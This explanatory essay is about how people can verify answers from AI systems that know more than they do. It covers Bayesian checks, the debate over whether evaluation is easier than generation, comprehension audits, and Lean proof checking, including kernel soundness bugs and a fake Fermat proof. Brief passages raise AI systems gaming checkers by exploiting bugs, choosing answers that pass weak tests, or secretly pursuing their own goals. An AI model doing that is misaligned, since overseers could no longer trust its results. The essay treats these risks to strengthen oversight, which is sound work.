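# How people can verify answers from systems that know more than they do

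## What it means to verify an answer you could not have produced

People often have to decide whether to accept an answer they could not have worked out themselves. Patients do this with a diagnosis, jurors with a chemist's testimony, and users of artificial intelligence with systems that draw on more written knowledge than anyone could read in a lifetime. Plato raised the problem in the fourth century BC. In his dialogue *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether someone who is not a doctor can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

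Socrates concludes that nobody can verify an answer they could not have produced. His companion Critias has proposed that temperance, the virtue they are trying to define, is a "science of science": knowledge of what knowledge is and of who has it. Socrates grants for the moment that such a science might exist and asks what its owner could do with it. To test a doctor, the owner would have to judge whether the doctor's words about health and disease are true and the treatments right, which takes medical knowledge. So only another doctor can pick out an impostor, and a general expertise in knowledge doesn't help. If it did, Socrates says, people who had it could hand every task to somebody who understood it, and no false pilot, doctor or general would get past them.

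Judging an answer sometimes takes the same knowledge as giving it, but plainly not always. The simplest exceptions are in arithmetic.

### Producing, checking, understanding, believing

In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, the mathematician Carl Pomerance (1996) recalls a school contest from around 1960, before pocket calculators, that allowed five minutes to factor 8051, which means finding smaller whole numbers that multiply to make it. The slow method is trial division, which tries dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes (numbers with no factors except 1 and themselves). It can stop at about 90, the square root of 8051, because two numbers larger than that would multiply to more than 8051. Pomerance was fairly sure he could finish the divisions in time, but he first spent a couple of minutes looking for a clever way, started dividing too late, and missed the problem.

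The prime factors of 8051 are 83 and 97. Finding them by trial division means trying 22 smaller primes before reaching 83. Checking them takes one multiplication: 83 × 100 is 8300, and subtracting 83 × 3, or 249, leaves 8051. A contestant who could not have found the factors in five minutes could still confirm them in ten seconds.

A clever way to factor 8051 is to write it as 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7². Because a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), this immediately gives 83 × 97. Anyone can confirm that the factors are right by multiplying them, but someone who sees the two squares also understands why 8051 has these factors and why both are close to 90.

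A person can also have good reason to believe the answer without doing any arithmetic, for instance after reading it in an article by a specialist in factoring. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) argues more generally in *Experts* that a novice can lack an expert's reasons and still have reasons to think that the expert's reasons are good.

Producing an answer, checking it, understanding why it is true and having good reason to believe it are therefore four separate things, and a person can often do one without the others. A lucky guesser can produce 83 and 97 with no good reason to believe they are right, and someone with a pocket calculator can check them without understanding why they work. Understanding is probably the most likely of the four to mislead, because a wrong explanation can feel as clear and satisfying as a right one. The judge, meaning the person (or weaker system) who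 must decide whether to accept an answer that they could not have produced, needs good reason to believe it. Checking the answer is the most direct way to get that reason, and understanding why the answer is true is useful but not necessary.

How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce it depends on the exact claim. Multiplying 83 by 97 does not establish that 83 and 97 are themselves prime, so a contestant who claims to have factored 8051 completely must also show that they are. This is easy here, because it is enough to check that neither is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. The claim that 8053 is prime is true but harder to check, because there are no factors to multiply, and a judge with no better method has to try dividing it by all twenty-four primes up to 89.

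When an answer is easier to check than to produce, the difference can be enormous. RSA numbers are products of two large secret primes, published by the company RSA to test how hard such products are to factor. Stephen Weis factored one of them, the 270-digit RSA-896, in September 2026 with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to one graphics processor running for thirty years. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and both factors, which a home computer can multiply in a tiny fraction of a second. The person checking does not need to know how the software works, or whether it would work on any other number. Pomerance remarks that people who factor numbers can generally get by quite well without proving that their method works, because anyone can easily test the factor it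 produces.

### How a system can exceed its judge

The contestant who misses 8051 lacks only time. A judge may lack other things, and the remedy differs.

A system may know more facts than the person checking its answer. Suppose it warns a doctor that two drugs interact badly, and few doctors know of the interaction. The doctor could not have produced the warning, but can look up those two drugs in a few minutes. Confirming a fact the system has already picked out is usually much easier than recalling the right one out of millions, provided that a reference the doctor trusts contains it.

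A system may also combine more facts than its judge can hold in mind. A diagnosis might rest on forty test results, a family history and a dozen research papers. The doctor could confirm every item and still not know whether together they support the diagnosis, or whether the system left out a forty-first result that pointed to something else. Looking things up does not help much here, because the doctor still has to weigh all the evidence together and cannot look up a result that the answer never mentions.

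A system may also reason for longer. A chain of argument fails if any step it depends on fails. If each step had a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the rest, a thousand steps would all be right only about 37% of the time. A judge who finds the first fifty sound has learned little about the conclusion. Long mathematical proofs are the standard example. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) credits one such proof, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, to the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge working with Claude.

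Hard answers tend to involve more than one of these gaps, and it is easy to close one and think the whole answer has been verified. A reader who looks up every reference in a long legal argument and finds them all genuine has checked the facts, but the argument may still not follow from them.

### The answer and its source

Sixteen days before Weis's result, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI startup Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X and claimed that it divides RSA-260, another of the challenge numbers. *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, Hall's report for *Scientific American*, describes the confusion that followed. Lu said his method was "good old paper and pencil", which Hall found dubious and possibly a joke. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor the previous record-holder in 2020, expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation as that effort,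 which reportedly kept thousands of computers busy for months.

That explanation gave grounds to doubt Lu as a source, but the doubt did not matter because dividing the known number by Lu's number leaves no remainder. Cook (2026) printed both factors the same day in *New RSA number factored*, so anyone could check the division.

People can check an answer by testing it directly, or they can judge its source by asking what it knows, how often it has been right and what it stands to gain. A test can settle whether an answer is right, but only for the claim tested. For example, the division proves Lu right about the factor and gives no reason to believe the claim about the paper and pencil. Judging the source covers many answers at once, including those that nobody can check, but it only indicates how often they are likely to be right. If a doctor is right nine times in ten, a patient can't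 tell from that rate whether their own diagnosis is correct.

The test that Plato gives Socrates combines judging a source with checking its individual answers. Socrates wants to know whether a supposed doctor really is one, and he considers only checking the doctor's statements and treatments one at a time, by the standards of medicine. He passes over cruder evidence that anybody can gather, such as whether the patients get better. That evidence is weak, since many people recover without help and some die under excellent care, but it still has some value, which can be calculated.

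### What a passed check is worth

Few checks are as good as multiplying out a factorisation in full. In the broad sense, a check is any procedure whose result is more likely if the answer is right than if it is wrong, or the reverse. For example, someone told that 8051 is 83 × 97 could check only the last digits. Since 3 × 7 is 21, the product must end in 1, and 8051 does. Every right answer passes this check, but so do some wrong ones, such as 73 × 107, which is 7811. Two numbers picked at random from those ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 will pass about one time in four.

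A judge who relies on imperfect checks will make two kinds of error: false acceptances, which are wrong answers accepted, and false rejections, which are right answers rejected. The judge can eliminate false acceptances by rejecting every answer, or false rejections by accepting every answer. How to trade them off depends on the stakes. A pharmacist confirming a dose should tolerate many false rejections, while someone looking for ideas to try out can tolerate false acceptances.

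The rule for what a pass is worth is easiest to state in odds, the chance that the answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. An answer with a 75% chance of being right has odds of 3 to 1. In the form that Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, teach it to students at MIT, the new odds are the old odds times a number called the Bayes factor. For a passed check that gives:

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of right answers that pass ÷ share of wrong answers that pass)

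Suppose that 75% of a system's answers to some sort of question are right, and that a check passes 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The Bayes factor is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. The odds go from 3 to 1 up to 4.5 to 1, which is a chance of about 82%. The judge began at 75%, so the check has added very little. Now let the check pass only 5% of wrong answers, with everything else the same. The factor becomes 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18, the odds become 54 to 1, and the chance is about 98%. Counting out 2,000 answers, 1,500 of them right, gives the same results:

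| Check | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Share of passing answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 60% of wrong answers | 1,350 of 1,500 | 300 of 500 | 82% |
| Passes 5% of wrong answers | 1,350 of 1,500 | 25 of 500 | 98% |

Both checks pass nine in ten right answers, and nearly all the difference between them comes from how many wrong answers they pass. If the lenient check passed every right answer, the chance that an answer it passes is right would rise only from 82% to 83%. Whether a doctor's patients recover is probably a lenient check on the doctor, because so many of them would have recovered under an impostor.

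The same rule applies to a failed check, using the shares that fail instead of the shares that pass. The chance that the answer is right drops to 24% after it fails the stricter check and to 43% after it fails the lenient one. A judge who rejects everything that fails either check makes 150 false rejections in the 2,000.

The odds that an answer is right before it is checked matter as much as the check, and estimating them requires a judgement about the source. Orloff and Bloom give the example of a medical screening test that detects 99% of cases and wrongly flags 2% of healthy people. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by about 50, which is the test's Bayes factor. If only one person in two hundred has the disease, the odds after a positive result are still only about 1 to 4, so about four out of five people who test positive are healthy. Similarly, if a system solves one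 in two hundred of the very hard problems it attempts, and the check on its solutions is as accurate as this test, about four-fifths of the solutions that pass will be wrong.

A check is worthless if its result is equally likely whether the answer is right or wrong, which is what a Bayes factor of 1 means. For example, a judge who asks a chatbot whether it is sure learns nothing from a yes if the chatbot would have said yes whether or not its answer was correct.

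Several weak checks can together provide strong evidence. Their factors multiply if the checks are conditionally independent, which means that among right answers, and likewise among wrong ones, passing one check doesn't change the chance of passing another. Seven independent passes at a factor of 1.5 multiply to about 17, nearly as good as one pass on the stricter check. But if right answers pass each check 90% of the time, they pass all seven only 48% of the time, so requiring all seven passes would reject more than half of them. And if the checks all miss the same mistakes, the later passes add much less evidence than the multiplication suggests.

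All of this assumes the pass rates are known, and the one that matters most, the rate for wrong answers, is usually the hardest to measure. Measuring it requires answers already known to be wrong, which are scarce for questions beyond the judge's ability. The rate also depends on where the wrong answers come from. Random guesses fail the last-digit test three times in four, but somebody who knows about the test and wants to get a false factorisation past it will choose one that passes, such as 73 × 107, every time. The Bayes factor for that person's answers is 1, so a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

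## Deciding what kind of check a question allows

How well a judge can check an answer depends mostly on the question. Anyone can check the product of 83 and 97 by multiplying, but a diagnosis based on forty test results is much harder to confirm. Researchers who hope to give difficult work to AI systems disagree about how often a good check exists for answers that draw on more information than any one person has.

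### The case that evaluation is easier

The AI researcher Jan Leike made the optimistic case in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), an essay about OpenAI's plan to have AI systems do much of the research on alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend) while people evaluated the results. This saves effort only if evaluating an answer is easier than generating it, which Leike thinks is true in most fields.

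The clearest support comes from the theory of computation. Suppose a delivery driver has to make a round trip through twenty towns and wants to know whether any route is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. There are about 60 million billion possible routes, but if somebody hands the driver one of 990 kilometres, the driver can confirm that the answer is yes by adding up twenty distances. The route is a certificate, which is extra material that makes an answer easy to check.

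NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, such as its square or cube. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP also contains questions whose certificates are quick to check but whose answers are slow to find.

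Leike sees the same pattern outside mathematics. Football fans who could never play professionally can tell who is winning, and shoppers who could never build a smartphone can compare two of them. Academic papers are notoriously hard to judge, but Leike finds some encouragement in an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, even though Leike estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to produce and about 12 hours in total to review.

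That figure is less impressive than it looks. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees that agree may have missed the same mistake. The reviews probably carry some information, but Leike concedes that it may only be about what gets a paper into NeurIPS.

Leike also lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Code that might be malicious is hard to review if nobody dares to run it, and rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't see what is in the pills, so the market fills up with poor ones.

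### What buyers cannot see

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks most products are like the supplements. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he considers things around his house, such as a keyboard, a water bottle and a refrigerator. He expects that close research into almost any of them would turn up a flaw that makes his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers who don't know about a flaw can't take it into account, so the manufacturer gains nothing by removing it. Wentworth expects alignment research by AI systems to go wrong in the same way, because the people commissioning it don't know what to look for.

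In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth (2022) also objects to the argument from NP. NP consists of questions whose answers are easy to check, so the argument doesn't apply to other questions. As a counterexample from outside NP, he points out that writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

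A commenter on Wentworth's essay replied that a judge who asks for a program that stops, and gets a baffling one, can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops. This is a good reply, and it applies beyond programs. The judge will reject more correct answers but no longer has to settle the hard cases. Asking again doesn't help if the only right answers are baffling, or if an answer looks clear but has a flaw the judge overlooks.

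The argument about household goods also has a weakness. A buyer only needs a fridge that is worth its price. One reader of Wentworth's 2024 essay also reported that learning more about popular products mostly turned up clever features. Somebody could count the serious flaws in a random sample of products, but that would be expensive, and for now both sides rely mostly on examples.

The examples also tend to be about different claims. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that a team of engineers needs years to code a website like Instagram, while anyone can quickly check that the site works. But a visitor who sees the photos load learns very little about whether a thief could read the private messages. Leike is mostly right about checking whether something does its job and which of two things does it better, but Wentworth is right that checking for serious flaws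 can be much harder.

### Claims with short certificates and claims without

The delivery driver can confirm that a route is 990 kilometres long by adding up the distances. Confirming that no route is shorter means ruling out a shorter one among all 60 million billion possible routes. Good software can rule out huge numbers of routes at once, but no known kind of proof is short for every possible set of towns.

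"This plan works" is often like the first claim, because one successful trial may be enough to show it. "No better plan exists" and "this has no hidden flaw" are like the claim that no route is shorter. They cover every alternative plan or every way something could go wrong, but a single counterexample can refute either one. In the discussion of Wentworth's 2022 essay, one participant notes that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security hole but usually easy to confirm a correct report of one. The participant had looked at entries to a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Another objected that a judge who fixes every reported flaw still doesn't know whether any remain.

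Some sweeping claims have short certificates. Saying that 8053 is prime rules out every possible factor other than 1 and itself, yet mathematicians can write a short certificate for any prime, even one hundreds of digits long. Interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover, can establish claims that have no known short certificate.

It also matters who has to produce the certificate. Whoever created the RSA numbers knew that each had exactly two prime factors, because they had just multiplied them together. Outsiders have no known quick way to confirm this from the number alone, but they could confirm it at once if the creator gave them the factors. So a judge should ask for a certificate along with the answer, while the system still has what it used to find the answer. For software, the certificate could be a proof that the code does what the customer wants, although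 stating exactly what the customer wants can take as much work as writing the code.

### Universality

Without a certificate, the judge has to reason about the answer, and the system may know something important that the judge doesn't. Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, tries to define how much a judge would need to know to be safe. The judge can be a person, a team or a person with AI assistants. Roughly, a judge is universal if its own reasoning can reach everything the system knows that bears on the answer. For example, if a system proposes a computer design with a backdoor and knows that the backdoor would work, a universal judge knows that too.

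The formal definition uses an observer who may learn anything about what the judge and the system believe. For every quantity X, the observer must expect X to be whatever the judge estimates:

E[X | I] = E[J(X) | I]

Here E is the observer's expectation, J(X) is the judge's estimate of X, and I is the information about what the judge and the system believe. Suppose the judge puts the chance that a bridge is safe at 30% and the system puts it at 90%. The observer has to use 30%, trusting that the judge has already taken into account whatever led the system to estimate 90%.

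Christiano counts as a system's beliefs anything one could reasonably infer from its behaviour, even if the system doesn't report it. For example, a chess program's moves can show that it treats a position as lost. A universal way of judging would have to meet the standard for every system, ideally with only slightly more computing power than the system has.

Christiano worries most about systems that work well without anyone knowing why. For example, a search through millions of programs might find one that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers according to certain rules and reading off a single entry. The other entries might encode true facts about the economy, but nothing in the program labels them. The judge would have to work out what the numbers stand for to use those facts or to notice that the program was relying on them. Christiano hopes that an idealised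 judge could do this but doubts that any practical version he describes would be universal without further ideas.

The definition also depends on whom the observer trusts, and an observer can trust a bad judge. Christiano accepts this and hopes for a better definition.

Universality matters for answers that one missing fact could overturn, such as the diagnosis that leaves out a forty-first test result. A judge doesn't need it to check the factors of RSA-896.

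### The comparison with large organisations

Nobody understands every part of a modern airliner, but passengers have good reason to board one, because specialists test and certify the parts separately. An organisation might judge an AI system's answers in the same way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes something like this for the code and experiments that AI now produces inside AI companies. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and question the team responsible for it, who would have to answer without AI assistance. No single person would need to understand everything, as long as somebody understood each key aspect. If the team failed, it would have to stop developing that piece of work until it fixed the problem.

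The comparison has several limits. Engineers know what a wing is for and why it holds, so they can work out which tests it needs to pass. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the licensing of nuclear operators, for instance, covers systems whose principles people understand well, while the principles of AI are not yet well understood. Even their audit does not require anyone to explain an AI model's behavior beyond what the industry generally knows.

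Many answers, like the diagnosis from forty test results, also don't divide into parts as neatly as an aircraft does. Even an aircraft can be dangerous when each part works as designed, and airliners have flown into the ground while the autopilot did exactly what its specification required. After a crash, investigators can study what happened and manufacturers can change the design, but a judge who gets one chance to accept or reject an answer can't learn from failures this way.

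Organisations also rely on people with different training to catch one another's mistakes, but copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes. The copies can also produce work much faster than people can review it. Bodkin and colleagues expect this to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts could not understand at all.

### Tasks with no crisp standard of success

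Certifying the parts of an answer separately also requires someone who can judge each part. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that in alignment research there is often nobody who can judge them reliably. Experts reliably agree on what counts as success in a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, but they may reasonably disagree about a fuzzy one. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Nearly everybody can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't say exactly how. The difficult ones are those that people systematically misjudge. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, and gave it up only after decisive experiments and a new theory.

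Choosing a fridge can also be a fuzzy task. No amount of computing will find the fridge that best serves a buyer's long-term values if the buyer can't say what those values are. By contrast, a computer with enough time could compare every route through twenty towns.

Bowkis and colleagues mainly consider how to decide whether a new AI system is safe to use. Researchers can't release a dangerous system to see whether it does harm, so they have to run substitute tests and judge what the results mean. For example, they might study a weaker model deliberately made deceptive, then ask how much they can learn from it about whether the new system is secretly pursuing its own goals.

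Breaking the safety assessment into smaller questions doesn't remove that judgement, because one of the smaller questions is how relevant each experiment is, and experts are likely to disagree about it. Most existing schemes for breaking up hard questions assume that a person can answer each part clearly and correctly. If the experts overrate an experiment, every assessment that relies on it may be wrong. The answers are also hard to combine, because ten reassuring studies are worth much less if they all depend on one doubtful assumption.

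Science often recovers from bad judgements because later experiments expose them. In alignment research, a wrongly accepted answer could do serious damage before anyone noticed. Training AI systems on reviewers' approval adds to the risk because it tends to remove the mistakes reviewers catch and leave the ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues still think breaking up a question is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. It is an open question whether the hardest parts of alignment research can be broken up this way.

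Leike (2026) reports in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers at Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. Leike is still more optimistic than before, partly because many kinds of alignment research have measurable results, and partly because human researchers should be able to understand the work of an AI system about as good as they are. Leike does not extend this optimism to systems whose work people can no longer understand, and calls aligning those an unsolved problem.

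### Sorting questions by the check they allow

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Research that aims to raise a measurable score is the easiest to evaluate, and ordinary experimental science is somewhat harder. In philosophy and futurism, people have to rely on "just thinking about it", and Carlsmith considers humanity's record of reaching agreement in those fields much weaker.

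Sorting individual questions is more useful to a judge than sorting whole pieces of work, because one piece can raise several questions that allow different checks. Anyone can test whether a website loads, but testing the claim that its code has no security holes usually requires trying to find one. The table gives the strongest check that each kind of question normally allows.

| Strongest check | Questions that allow it | Example | What the check can miss |
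|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Those with an exact statement and rules for deriving it | Does this theorem follow from these axioms? | The formal statement may differ from what the judge meant |
| Sampling | Those about many similar parts that a judge can check one at a time | Are at least 95% of the entries in this catalogue correct? | One rare but disastrous error |
| Prediction | Those about something that people will later observe | Will the river flood this week? | The result may come too late for the decision |
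| Challenge by a rival | Those where a flaw is hard to find but easy to confirm | Does this code have a security hole? | A flaw that the rival also misses or keeps quiet about |
| Only the source's credibility | Those where the judge can get no other evidence in time | What did the only witness hear? | A usually reliable source may be wrong this time |

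## Checking a formal proof that nobody has read

Formal proof is the strongest check available, and it works even when a proof is too long for anyone to read. In November 2026 mathematicians accepted a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody, including the mathematician who released it, could explain from end to end. Computers checked the steps, but people still had to make sure they were checking the right thing.

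### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians. A user gives Lean a statement, such as 83 × 97 = 8051, followed by a proof. A small program inside Lean, the kernel, checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. For example, one rule allows a proof to conclude B once it has established A and "if A then B". The kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules.

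The steps are so small that people rarely write them out. They type commands that amount to "simplify this", or ask an AI model for the whole proof, and other parts of Lean turn the result into steps. None of that software has to be reliable, because the kernel checks whatever it produces. It also doesn't matter whether the author understood the proof, found it by luck or meant to deceive.

The rules could be inconsistent, in which case they would allow a proof of any statement. Few mathematicians worry much about this. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's rules are consistent exactly when the standard axioms of set theory are consistent together with the assumption that infinitely many "inaccessible" sizes of infinite set exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, proved the stronger result that Lean's rules and this extended set theory allow proofs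 of exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

A judge who trusts the kernel can therefore skip the proof and read only the statement. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Its proof is hundreds of pages long, but the judge only has to confirm that one short line of Lean states the theorem correctly.

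### Buzzard's four questions

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a November 2026 post on the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London sets out four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially one written by AI. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the formal statement? Does it exploit a fault in Lean?

To show how a statement can go wrong, Buzzard offers this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

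∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement because a false statement can be well formed. Requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0 fixes it.

This mistake is fairly safe, since nobody can prove a false statement and the author will eventually wonder why. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author had allowed only odd values of a, b and c. Then aⁿ + bⁿ is even and cⁿ is odd, so they are never equal. The kernel would accept a proof a few lines long, but that proof would establish almost nothing about Fermat's theorem.

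Reading a formal statement usually takes only modest training. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), the mathematician Mitchell Taylor reports that about ten hours of classes were enough to check later that AI had formalised Taylor's own papers correctly. Some statements are much harder to check. The AI company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with a famously long proof, and its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the important definitions carefully, and considers the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A proof is good evidence that no mistake has made the statement false, but weaker evidence that no mistake has made it too easy to prove.

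Compiling the code means having Lean process all of it without errors, which can take a lot of memory. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard tried to compile it and ran out of memory. He would not vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most people have no such machine, so they have to trust somebody else's report that a very large proof compiled.

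A Lean file that compiles may still not prove the intended theorem. It could end with a theorem named after Fermat but have changed the meaning of a symbol a thousand lines earlier, or it could add an axiom that assumes the answer. A tool called Comparator guards against this. Whoever is checking the proof writes the theorem's statement in a separate file and leaves the proof blank. That file relies only on Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts review. Comparator then confirms that the submitted theorem has exactly this statement and uses only permitted axioms. In *Validating a Lean Proof*, from The Lean Language Reference, Lean's developers recommend Comparator for any proof that might be malicious, and they count AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious.

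Listing the axioms that a proof uses can quickly expose a fake. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that Lean had two methods for extracting part of a text. Given an absurdly distant position, one returned an empty text and the other returned the whole text. This mismatch made it possible to "prove" that an empty text was not empty, and Fermat's theorem followed from that contradiction in a few lines. Lean's editor displayed the usual blue ticks, but the proof needed an extra axiom, which amounts to assuming that Lean's compiler makes no mistakes. Anyone who asked Lean for the list of axioms would have seen this axiom.

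That fault lay outside the kernel. A fault inside the kernel is more serious because it may not show up in the list of axioms. The misstated Fermat theorem would be a good test for such a fault. The theorem is false, so if the kernel accepted a proof of it that used only the standard axioms, either mathematics would be inconsistent or, far more likely, the kernel would have a bug.

### Faults in the kernel

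On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, which meant that the kernel was at fault.

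*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, explains the fault. Lean lets users define new kinds of object, such as lists or trees, and put one definition inside another. To handle these nested definitions, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary definition. Any part of the original that didn't appear in the objects themselves was lost at this stage, so the kernel never checked it. Someone could put nonsense there and derive a contradiction from it. Lean's ordinary interface would have caught this, but it could be bypassed by sending the definition straight to the kernel.

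Nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated bug made it accept the nonsense. Its developers had already fixed the bug, but the version that checked the disproof was a week out of date. Kumar thinks the nonsense matched the bug by coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report.

Two independent checkers protect well against honest mistakes. But an author who looks for faults can find one in each checker and write a proof that exploits both faults, just as someone can choose a false factorisation that passes the last-digit test.

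Lawrence Paulson, who helped to create the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a harsher conclusion in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), complaining that Lean's designers put too much into the kernel. Isabelle's developers assume a few axioms and derive complicated definitions from them outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a contradiction. Paulson admitted that this is tedious. He also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

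Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam at OpenAI, using an AI specialised in cybersecurity, had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught them all. This is some evidence for using a second kernel, although it doesn't answer Paulson's point that a simpler kernel would have fewer mistakes to catch. On 24 August, Lean's developers published a second postmortem, about a hunt for kernel bugs.

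Lean also began to ship with kernels that come with proofs of their own. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which Claude wrote under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Claude also proved that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning we can interpret it as a collection of true facts about sets. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche can't accept one unless set theory is inconsistent or the computer fails to run con-leche as written.

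Trusting the proof about con-leche is slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked it. Con-leche could also go wrong if Lean's compiler translated it incorrectly into machine code. To guard against that, Breitner used AI to translate it into the language Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The result, con-ron, relies on a different compiler, which is unlikely to have the same bug.

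Breitner took up the work partly because some people feared that an AI system asked for a difficult proof might look for a bug in the checker instead. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI system try to exploit Lean without being told to. That is reassuring about the systems so far, but if the checker is sound, a judge doesn't have to rely on them not to try.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

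These kernels were ready shortly before their largest test yet. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as Lean code, with a short announcement and no paper. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the function's zeros, apart from some obvious ones, lie on a single line. This gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value.

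Alpöge did not have to write the formal statement, because Mathlib already contained one that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, then s has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or has the form −2(n + 1) for some natural number n. The formula uses n + 1 because n starts at 0, the convention that causes the problem in the Fermat example, so it gives the obvious zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on.

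Andrew Sutherland of MIT answered most of the other questions within hours. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte. Nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in a little over three. By the next day, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had repeated the main checks on other machines (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

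On 21 November Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct by all four of Buzzard's criteria. By then dozens of people had compiled the code. Comparator and a separate tool had both confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's. The kernels worked on an exported copy of the proof, a plain list of steps that can't run any code and so can't interfere with the program checking it. Five different kernels accepted it:

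| Kernel | Where it comes from | What its agreement adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Lean's developers maintain it | The standard check |
| nanoda | Chris Bailey wrote it separately in Rust | It is unlikely to have the same programming mistakes |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro based it closely on the official kernel | Rather less, since it had the same fault in July |
| con-leche | Claude wrote it, with a proof that it is consistent | It rules out mistakes in the checker's own algorithm |
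| con-ron | AI translated con-leche into Rust | It guards against faults in Lean's compiler |

Two problems came up during the checks, but neither was a rejection of the proof. Older copies of con-leche and con-ron could not process it because they didn't support one kind of definition it used, and lean4lean reached its step limit on five files until Sutherland raised the limit. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, noted on 22 November that the slowest part of the official Comparator run had not finished and that Buzzard was waiting for it.

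A shorter proof soon made that run much easier. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems, with identical statements. Rubinstein ran Comparator on it from start to finish in five hours. Every kernel in the table accepted it, as did a version of the official kernel that stops if memory becomes corrupted, so people no longer had to trust the original proof to accept the theorems.

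### What the papers prove and what the code proves

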